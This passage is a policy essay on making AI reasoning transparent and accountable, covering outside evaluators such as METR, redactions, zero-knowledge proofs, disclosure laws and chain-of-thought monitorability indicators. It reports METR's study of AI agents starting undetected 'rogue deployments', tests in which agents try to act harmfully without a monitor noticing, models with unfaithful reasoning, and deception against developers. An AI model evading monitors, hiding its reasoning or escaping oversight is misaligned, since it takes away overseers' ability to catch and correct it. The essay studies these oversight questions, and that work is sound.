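*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* criticized the lack of tools for checking summaries against the full text. Someone with access to both could run a simple test by inserting known remarks, such as a doubt about identity or a mention of a postcode, into a sample of traces and counting how many appear in the summaries. Developers could do this now and publish the result without disclosing any customer's reasoning.

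### Grades of access

Most proposals give different people different amounts of access. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* would give full reasoning to businesses that use AI in critical applications, enough data for research to safety researchers, and auditable decision processes to regulators. Davies and Bearman are more restrictive. They recommend raw access only for qualified third parties, by which they mean embedded evaluators, independent verification organisations, governments and accredited researchers. In the loan case, a reasonable scheme might look like this:

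| Who | What they would see | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Her data, the tested reasons for the refusal, and in a dispute the relevant parts of the raw text | Other people's data removed |
| The bank | The raw reasoning of its own agent | No training of models on it |
| Researchers | Large samples of raw reasoning | Approved projects; names removed |
| Accredited evaluators | Raw reasoning, internal models, relevant facts about design and training | Confidentiality; freedom to publish conclusions |
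| The regulator | Whatever an inquiry needs, including the preserved model | Secure handling |
| A court | Whatever bears on the case | Each side's expert may examine it under a confidentiality order |

The two proposals differ on whether the bank should see the reasoning. The bank is responsible for the refusal, so it has a strong claim to the text, but a competitor of the developer could open an account just as easily and read the text too. The developer could instead keep the raw text and give the bank only a hash of it. After a complaint, the developer would release the text, and the bank could use the hash to check that it was the original. This would protect the developer's secrets in the thousands of cases nobody disputes. But the bank couldn't routinely review its agent's reasoning, so the developer would have to do the monitoring.

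### What METR was allowed to see

The best evidence about outside access comes from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR examined whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

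The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. They could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn without public notice before approving its information for publication. All four named companies stayed to the end, but readers can't rule out that another took part, disliked the results and left.

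METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relationships with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a regulator or a customer choosing between developers would want those comparisons most. METR stands by its conclusions and says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

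### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise within days. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in the Indian Express, reports that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

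On 15 October, Anthropic announced much more open terms for METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these without revealing what was redacted.

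Few evaluators get these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, and those in the third also get employee-like access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the first tier. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Google DeepMind keeps discretion over access to raw reasoning, which it says it may grant if this is proportionate to a specific purpose, such as finding the limits of a model's hidden abilities.

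The headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) said the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. The first major result came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably causing most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, which readers would need to judge how long it could last.

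Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a faster race between companies is part of the danger METR was assessing. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and the public can't tell which motive is behind the redactions. METR was able to tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

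METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator bound by an approval clause might not have been able to publish that disagreement.

Formal rights over publication are a poor guide to how much the public will learn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but the company redacted nothing. They had based it only on Anthropic's internal risk report. The November team had more freedom to publish but had also seen far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Deeper access will probably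 bring more redactions, so the number of redactions alone is a poor measure of a company's openness.

This matters less if people can rely on an evaluator's judgement without seeing the evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that they can't yet do so for AI risk. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and she thinks opaque judgements won't help anyone develop them. An investor can use an auditor's one-page opinion because other accountants know the rules behind it. There are no comparable agreed rules for AI risk, so other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes in the method.

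Having a second party review the redactions is a partial solution. In March 2026, METR (2026) saw Anthropic's full report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions from the public version against four criteria, including their scope. A government body could review redactions in METR's own reports in the same way.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

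Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should be expert and independent, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is in tension with these criteria, because Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons beyond the fee to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

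*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged the problem and thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it model access and computing credits. METR still depends on the companies, because it can't do the evaluations if they stop inviting it.

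Bank supervision offers a better model. The main US regulator of national banks charges the banks to cover its costs, but a bank can't choose its examiner or dismiss one who finds problems. A levy on AI developers could fund evaluations in the same way if someone other than the developers assigned the evaluators. Nobody has set this up, so a developer that dislikes a report can choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

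The companies also fear that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. The Indian Express reports that two measures are under discussion: having company employees observe embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Under the first, staff would be less likely to speak frankly in front of a colleague, and METR has asked for private interviews. The second would make it harder for evaluators to notice that one company's monitoring was much worse than another's. A less damaging approach is to control information inside the evaluating organisation. METR (2026) already sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most restricted information from most of its own staff.

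### Proving which model decided

Although the applicant will never be an accredited evaluator, cryptography can still let her check that the decision came from the model and rules the bank says it used. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, argues that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding automated decisions to account. It proposes that an organisation commit to its rule in advance and later prove that it followed the rule, without revealing it.

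For a lending agent, this could work as follows:

1. Before the bank takes applications, the developer adds a long random number to the model's weights and publishes the hash of the result. The bank does the same with its instructions to the agent. These hashes are called commitments, because nobody can later swap in another model or set of instructions that matches them.
2. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the bank also has to fix the source of the random numbers. Otherwise it could run the application repeatedly until it got the answer it wanted.
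3. After a refusal, the developer and the bank produce a zero-knowledge proof. It establishes that the committed model, with the committed instructions and random numbers, refuses this application, and it reveals nothing else about them.
4. The applicant's lawyer checks the proof with ordinary software.

A toy version shows how anyone can check a calculation with hidden numbers. The formula in the earlier credit example was score = 2 × income − 3 × debt. Suppose the bank wants to keep the 2 and the −3 secret. To commit to a number, it multiplies that number by 5 and a random number by 8, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

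| | Secret number | Random number | Calculation | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 10 | 10 + 80 = 90 | **90** |
| Debt | −3 | 20 | −15 + 160 = 145 | **48** |

The bank publishes 90 and 48 in January. In June it refuses an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15. It tells her that her score was 35 and gives her the number 700, which is 40 × 10 + 15 × 20. She can now do two calculations:

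- From the published commitments: 40 × 90 + 15 × 48 = 4,320, remainder **52**.
- From what the bank told her: 5 × 35 + 8 × 700 = 5,775, remainder **52**.

The remainders match, so the score came from the committed formula. If the bank had secretly changed the −3 to −4, her score would have been 20 and the second calculation would have left a remainder of 74. In this toy version, the bank could cheat by looking for a replacement for 700 that made the remainders match. Real schemes use arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to find such a replacement.

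The applicant has learned her score but neither of the secret numbers. If a second applicant told her his score, they could work out both numbers. A full zero-knowledge proof avoids this by hiding the score too and showing only that it was below the pass mark of 50.

A language model performs billions of such operations, so proofs take a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proving a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The run itself would take seconds. *zkGPT* (2025) reported a proof for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. A bank could wait 15 minutes for a proof in a disputed case, but hardly for every application. Proofs would take longer still for the leading models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters, and for long chains of thought.

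A regulator that is allowed to see the weights doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof, because it can check the weights against the published hash and run the application again. These proofs are mainly useful to people whom the developer won't trust with the model, such as the applicant.

Such proofs would have helped CK, the Austrian woman whose credit company apparently sent her a different score from the one it had used. They can also establish that the chain of thought produced in court is the one the model wrote, unedited. But a proof shows only which model ran, not whether the model was sound. It will be valid even if the model marks people down for their postcode, or if the missed payments it counted against someone were another person's, and an authentic chain of thought may still be unfaithful.

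### When the government keeps the secret

In national security, the public may not even know that a decision took place. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the combination of classified decisions and inscrutable software a "double black box". In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she argues that AI makes it even harder to tell whether an operation was lawful, whether it was a good choice, who was at fault when it failed, and what justified it. The officials involved in a classified decision usually know their own reasons, but when they follow an AI recommendation, they may not fully understand it.

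Commercial secrecy can add to this when the government buys its AI from private companies. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, reports her warning that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially when a contractor trained it. Companies may also resist sharing their data or algorithms with the government. An official cleared to see every classified file about a strike might therefore still be unable to see the reasoning of the model that suggested it.

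Deeks mostly wants to strengthen bodies that are already allowed to see secrets. She proposes a law modelled on the one for covert action, requiring reports to Congress, and a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent expert staff. Handrinos (2026), in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, reports on a lecture where Deeks suggested that the president should have to approve high-risk uses. Deeks argued that people agree more easily on procedures than on what AI should be allowed to do. She doubts that international agreements would achieve much, because they would be hard to enforce.

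Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, supports more reporting but thinks it would be difficult in practice. The laws on covert action and war powers were written for separate, identifiable actions, while an AI system that supports battlefield command may run all day and influence thousands of decisions. Congress would have to specify which decisions or incidents require a report, and its members and their staff would need the expertise to understand the reports.

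Deeks also hopes that technology companies, allies and American states can act as checks, since they sometimes see what the public can't. Patel is sceptical about the companies, which have lobbied for the government to adopt AI and warned against regulation. A company also has little reason to expose failures in a system it sells.

Patel's own suggestion draws on the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. Congress required the government to review the court's important opinions for release, and the public has learned from the redacted versions how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules. Congress could require similar reviews for opinions and reports about AI. An agency could also make a cryptographic commitment to each model version it deploys by giving a congressional committee the version's hash, which would reveal nothing classified.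 If an inspector general later investigated a strike, the agency could not hand over a corrected version of the model and claim it was the one that had chosen the target.

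## Public disclosure and the laws that require it

Evaluators and courts can see material that developers don't publish. The public depends on what developers choose to disclose, usually in a system card, and what the law requires them to disclose.

The argument for publication is that it can change a company's behaviour without anyone ordering it to change. When developers report the same facts about each new model in the same form, researchers, customers and journalists can compare them. A company whose models are becoming harder to monitor gets bad publicity and may lose business, so it has a reason to keep them from getting worse. Publication can also help companies that want to keep their models' reasoning readable but don't want to be the only ones accepting the drawbacks, because each can see whether its competitors are doing the same.

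Davies and Bearman make both arguments in their November 2026 report, which follows several years of patchy voluntary disclosure. In 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* criticized Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 with no system card. Google had promised the Biden White House to publish reports on all significant new models but hadn't clearly said when, an excuse that a common form with a deadline would have removed.

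### Five conditions and five indicators

Davies and Bearman treat monitoring as a chain of five conditions. They propose an indicator for each, meaning a score or fact that developers would report regularly.

| What has to be true | Indicator | What the developer would provide |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a chain of thought and needs it for complex reasoning | Third-party access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details for qualified outsiders, with the terms of access |
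| People can read it | Naturalness | An average legibility score from 0 to 4, for several types of task |
| It reflects the model's computation | Faithfulness | Scores on several tests, before and after the later stages of training |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | The share of harmful acts that escape the monitor, and how the tested monitor differs from the one in use |
| Reading it adds something to watching the model's actions | Uplift | The monitor's results with actions only, with reasoning only, and with everything |

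If one condition fails, the later ones matter little. When several indicators worsen together, the trouble began at the earliest condition that failed. For the first condition, the July 2026 version of the paper required only access to the raw reasoning. The November version adds the architecture, because a model can keep writing a chain of thought while relying on it less.

Uplift, the improvement from letting a monitor read an agent's reasoning, depends on how well the monitor does without it. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of sabotage attempts by watching an agent's actions and 85% when it also reads the reasoning, an uplift of 25 percentage points. If engineers improve the monitor so that it catches 80% from the actions alone, and still 85% with the reasoning, the uplift falls to 5 points, although the reasoning is as informative as before. Davies and Bearman accept this, and say a shrinking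 gap would be a reason to reconsider how much effort to spend on preserving the chain of thought. That makes sense for catching misconduct but less sense for accountability, since a forum may need to know why an agent did something even when everyone agrees that it did.

Davies and Bearman chose the indicators from 21 candidates collected from research papers and developers' own reports. They scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on five criteria, which were how informative it is, whether a validated method exists, whether outsiders could verify the result, how easily developers could collect it, and how likely companies would be to agree. They then picked the best candidate for each condition, with a few exceptions. Third-party access scored 22 out of 25, while uplift scored only 16. Architecture scored 17, partly because companies consider it sensitive, but Davies and Bearman still included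 it. For faithfulness, they chose three complementary tests instead of one.

About ten researchers, some at leading developers, commented on the scores before the July version came out. But the scoring defines only what 1 and 5 mean, so scores in between depend on the scorers' judgement, and Davies and Bearman call the exact rankings indicative.

The detection rate in tests scored 19, and a record of real incidents in which models got past a monitor scored 18. A single point on a loosely defined scale decided whether the public would hear about test results or actual failures. The training pressure that developers put on the chain of thought was another candidate. It got full marks for informativeness but only 12 points in total, because outsiders can't verify it and companies guard it closely. The scoring method favours facts that companies are willing to share, which makes the proposal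 more realistic but somewhat less useful.

### What three developers report

Davies and Bearman then compared the five indicators with the system cards and research that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026.

OpenAI was the first to report uplift in an ordinary model release, in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it has continued to do so. It publishes overall detection results for models that aren't trying to evade the monitor, and separate results for tests in which they are. It also reports on legibility and faithfulness, using its own methods.

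Anthropic reports scores for unfaithful thinking in an automated audit of its models' behaviour. In these scores, unfaithful thinking appears consistently, though less in its more powerful models. To test detection, Anthropic uses several sets of adversarial examples and two published tests, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena, in which an agent tries to do something harmful without the monitor detecting it. It measures uplift by running SHADE-Arena with and without access to the reasoning.

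Google DeepMind comes closest to reporting the proposed legibility score. It tests detection on LinuxArena, on a version of its own codebase, and with honeypots, which are staged opportunities for a model to misbehave. It reports uplift in all three proposed conditions. Its safety reports don't systematically cover faithfulness, although its researchers have studied it elsewhere.

No developer reports the full set, but at least one has reported each indicator, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting them all is feasible. Their own ratings weaken this conclusion a little. They rate all three companies "partial" on the first four indicators and "full" only on uplift, so four of the five have no complete example. Uplift also got the lowest mark for outside verification of any indicator they chose, so the companies report most fully on the indicator that is hardest for outsiders to check.

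The results are also hard to compare, because each developer uses its own tasks and definitions. Davies and Bearman deliberately don't prescribe particular tests, because they worry that developers would optimise for a fixed test and that it would soon be out of date. But if Anthropic and OpenAI test different things, nobody can tell whose models are harder to monitor, and publication loses most of the competitive pressure it should create. Davies and Bearman partly address this by asking for a shared set of threats to test against. A stronger solution would be for an independent body to run the same tests on every company's models and regularly replace those tests with new ones.

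### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to make some disclosure compulsory, but the main statutes deal with dangerous models in general and say almost nothing about reasoning.

| Law | Who must report | What, and to whom | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation to the EU's AI Office on request; information to firms that build on the model; a public summary of training content; for the most powerful models, serious incidents to the AI Office | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
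| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency reports and, from large developers, a safety framework to the public; serious incidents and, from large developers, risk summaries to the state | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of comparable models | A safety framework to the public; serious incidents to the state within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

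The EU comes closest to addressing AI reasoning in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists work on making chain-of-thought reasoning transparent as an example of an emerging safety measure, but signatories can choose other measures. Signatories that make the most powerful models send the AI Office a report on each one before releasing it in Europe, and the public will see at most a summary. The AI Office can also ask a company for its evaluation results, so it could learn about a decline in monitorability that the company had never published.

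Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), such incidents include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert safety controls. A chain of thought would often be the best evidence of such deception. The deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, but Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that the statute doesn't define "discover". A company that doesn't read its agents' reasoning may therefore have less to report than one that does. Large developers also send the state a confidential summary,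 normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

SB 53 could also affect the transparency of AI reasoning through the frameworks it requires large developers to publish for managing catastrophic risks. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. If OpenAI promised in its framework not to release a model below a certain level of monitorability, California could enforce that promise. But nothing requires OpenAI to make it, and a company that expects enforcement has a reason to keep its promises vague.

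The RAISE Act follows much the same approach, and Illinois lawmakers took up the subject in SB 315. The penalties in California and New York are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that SB 53 counts as large, the maximum fine for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue. The EU's 3% fine would cost the same company $15 million, and it grows with revenue.

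These laws would not directly help the woman whose bank refused her a loan. SB 53 focuses on risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The EU requires developers to inform the firms that build on their models, which would help her indirectly because the bank could learn about a model's known limitations before using it to decide on loans.

### Auditors, but no duty to hire one

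Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had included third-party audits in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 53 left them out. *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, February 2026) reported Wiener's prediction that audits might return under the next governor, but they returned before then in a weaker form.

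On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI companies' compliance with Californian law must register with the state from 1 January 2029. Registered auditors can't review their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably impair their objectivity, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called Independent Verification Organizations, which the state will vet. Neither law requires AI developers to be audited, but an audit can reduce their liability for harm.

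These audits cover the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Since state law doesn't require monitorable reasoning, an auditor could approve a company without looking at its models' chains of thought. That may change. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside AI companies. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation, including continuing oversight of developers. The state already requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent audits for child safety, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

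The federal government has preferred self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord's terms go further than California's because each company would have an auditor. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that dismissed its auditor would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

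### Does disclosure discipline anyone?

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest test so far of whether reputational pressure can preserve monitorability. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in the model's monitorability, and the report drew a lot of criticism. Senator Chris Van Hollen questioned OpenAI's chief executive about the model and called for a risk assessment. OpenAI released Astra anyway, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough.

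That pressure had little time to work. AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the start of the release to 3 September, the day OpenAI published the system card. OpenAI had already decided to release the model by the time outsiders could read about the decline. If a company had to publish monitorability results several weeks before release, critics could at least speak while it could still change its mind, though competitors would also get notice.

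Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if it had expected no publicity, but the decline continued in some tests of GPT-6.2 in November, so the criticism hadn't reversed it by then. OpenAI took much of that criticism because it had measured the problem and published the result, which gives other companies a reason not to run such tests. A developer that ran none would have had nothing to admit. Voluntary disclosure can only last if staying silent hurts a company more than publishing bad news.

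*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data.

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
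| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the questions also became harder. Only nine stayed the same and 55 were new, and the 2025 edition included four companies for the first time. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly advises caution about the comparison. Other evidence that companies are disclosing less doesn't depend on the questions. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its 2024 model but not of its 2025 model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

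The index seems to have some influence on companies that take part. After the researchers sent out draft scores, the companies clarified or corrected their disclosures, and the average score rose by almost ten points. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Avoiding a low rank was apparently not a concern for xAI and Midjourney, which both ranked low.

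Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that the results mostly depend on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. IBM's score of 95 supports this by showing that a company can answer nearly every question and stay in business. But IBM sells to other businesses and doesn't compete for the most capable model, so its example is less persuasive for OpenAI, whose design secrets are worth more to competitors.

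The index also barely covers reasoning. Only one of its 100 questions is about whether users can see the intermediate text a model produces, so a company could hide all of it and still score 99. The Frontier Model Forum would object even to that question. In its issue brief, also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the Forum declines to recommend publishing raw reasoning because public exposure would put pressure on developers to make the text look nice. Publishing scores about the reasoning avoids this problem, provided developers don't train the model to improve the scores. But companies' record on other safety tests isn't encouraging. According to the index, only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out, and only IBM gave outsiders enough code and prompts to repeat the tests.

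### What Canada's register left out

Governments can also publish information about their own use of AI. In November 2025, Canada released a register of AI systems in its federal departments and agencies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examined all 409 entries. Each entry has fields for the system's purpose, users, developer, data sources, capabilities, results and whether it uses banks of personal information.

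Government employees use 86% of the systems, mostly for efficiency. Das and colleagues found that the register describes the technology but leaves out much of what people do with it. It systematically obscures how much discretion officials keep, what training they need, and how they deal with uncertain results. It presents the systems as reliable tools, although some contribute to decisions that a person might want to contest. Das and colleagues call this "visibility without contestability".

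The analysis covered only the text of the register, not the systems themselves, so it can't show whether officials handle uncertainty badly in practice. Canada also has a separate assessment of automated decisions, which covers some of what the register omits, but the omission still matters for accountability. Suppose an entry for a government lending programme read "tool that helps officers prioritise applications" and labelled the tool "internal". An applicant would learn that the tool exists, but not whether officers ever overrule it or whom to ask about her own case. The label would also suggest that the tool had nothing to do with her.

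The same could happen with the five indicators. A developer could publish a legibility score of 3.4 and a detection rate of 92% for every model, and readers would still not know who reads the alerts or what happens when the detection rate falls. Davies and Bearman suggest that developers might also disclose their internal policies on monitorability, although this isn't one of their five indicators. It would also help if each developer stated in advance which result would make it delay a release and who would decide.

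### Minimum levels, audits and limits on design

Several proposals go beyond disclosure. O'Keefe and Winter recommend a minimum level of monitorability. This would address the weakness that Astra exposed, because a company could no longer announce a decline in monitorability and carry on. It would also protect a careful company from being undercut, at least by competitors that had joined the agreement.

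The main difficulty is measuring whether a model meets the minimum. If companies agreed on a g-mean² score of at least 0.7, the same model might score 0.74 with one monitor and 0.66 with another. A developer could also pass by choosing easy tests. METR has built an independent benchmark called SHUSHCAST, which could become a common test, but any fixed test gives developers a reason to train for it. A model could then pass while becoming harder to monitor in ways the test doesn't measure.

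A strict minimum could also eventually limit how capable a model is allowed to become, because OpenAI has found that better text prediction in itself helps models reason without writing. Some people would welcome that limit, but a company that thinks its new model is both more useful and better behaved would not. Competitors outside the agreement could keep releasing more capable models. An agreement between leading companies to hold back products might also raise questions under competition law, which is a reason for a government to set the minimum.

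The Frontier Model Forum is less strict. In its brief, it asks developers to publish monitorability evaluations, to treat monitorability as a key safety feature, and to consider giving up a slight gain in capability if it would make the chain of thought much less legible, but it says other considerations may override these norms. Each company judges whether its own reasons are good, so it could set the norms aside for a bad reason as easily as for a good one, such as using a training method that makes a model safer but its reasoning harder to read.

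Compulsory audits would address developers' mostly evaluating their own models. Davies and Bearman want embedded evaluators or an Independent Verification Organization to repeat their comparison with deeper access than public documents allow. An auditor could check whether the monitor in a published test is the one the company really uses. The argument against requiring audits now is that auditors have no settled standard for a monitorable model, so they might check only whether the company followed its own procedures. California's offer of reduced liability could make this worse by giving companies a financial reason to pick a lenient auditor. Someone would also need the power to act when an audit finds that monitorability has declined.

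The most direct approach is to restrict designs that let models reason at length without writing. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal from Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, published by the DeepMind Institute, to preserve transparent architectures through company commitments or possibly regulation. A developer wanting to move away from written reasoning would have to show that its model was no harder to monitor. Under a milder proposal from Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, developers would have outsiders verify their models' opaque serial depth, which measures how much a model can compute without an interpretable step. Developers would also publish a policy on which designs could damage monitoring and what evidence would rule that out.

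Regulators could check whether a model meets a limit on depth before training begins, and a company couldn't improve its result by choosing easier tests. But depth is only one cause of the decline, so a model could meet the limit and still be hard to monitor. A limit also needs a definition of an interpretable step, and a model's measured depth can depend heavily on that definition, as DiffusionGemma's does. A legislature that chose the wrong definition could ban a design whose reasoning people can read.

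Shah and Dragan's requirement is more promising than a fixed limit because it shifts the burden of proof to the developer without banning a particular design. If a developer's own tests showed a substantial decrease, as they did for Astra, the developer would have to satisfy another party before release. That party would need the raw reasoning, a common set of tests and the authority to block the release. California's new verification organisations might eventually supply the tests and the expertise, but the state would have to give them the authority or assume it itself.

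## Whether seeing the reasoning earns trust

The claim that disclosure builds trust could mean three things. People who read an AI system's reasoning may trust the system more, get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, or think better of the bank or developer responsible for it. Any of these can happen without the others, but experiments that find one are often cited as evidence for another.

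Suppose the bank responds to complaints by having a loan officer review the lending agent's recommendations and reasoning. The bank hopes he will catch mistakes such as the two missed payments that belong to someone else. But if the reasoning is persuasive, he may approve mistakes he would have caught without it.

### What good reliance looks like

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does with advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

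Suppose the agent recommends approving or refusing 100 applications, and 80 of its recommendations are right. Three officers review them:

| Officer | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |
| Accepts selectively | 75 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 75 + 15 = 90 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 64 + 4 = 68 |

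The selective officer wrongly overrules the agent five times, but he also stops 15 of its 20 mistakes. A bank that measured trust by counting agreements would prefer the officer who accepts everything. It also couldn't tell the selective officer from the random one, since both accept 80 recommendations.

The example depends on having only two options, so that rejecting a wrong recommendation automatically produces the right decision. If the agent were answering open questions, the selective officer would start with 75 right answers and have to work out the other 20 himself. He would need to get at least six of those right to beat the officer who accepts everything.

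Greater trust reduces under-reliance on AI but increases over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that users' trust correlated negatively with under-reliance (−0.90 to −0.74) and positively with over-reliance (0.50 to 0.78 across tasks). Agreeing with advice that matches what a person already thought reveals little about reliance, so some experiments, including the one in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), look only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

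### A hiring test with 752 people

Researchers had doubts about explanations before reasoning models existed. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system, whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues found the same effect for language models in 2025, although showing sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. Reasoning models offered some hope of a better result, because a chain of thought can include expressions of doubt and reversals that might warn a reader.

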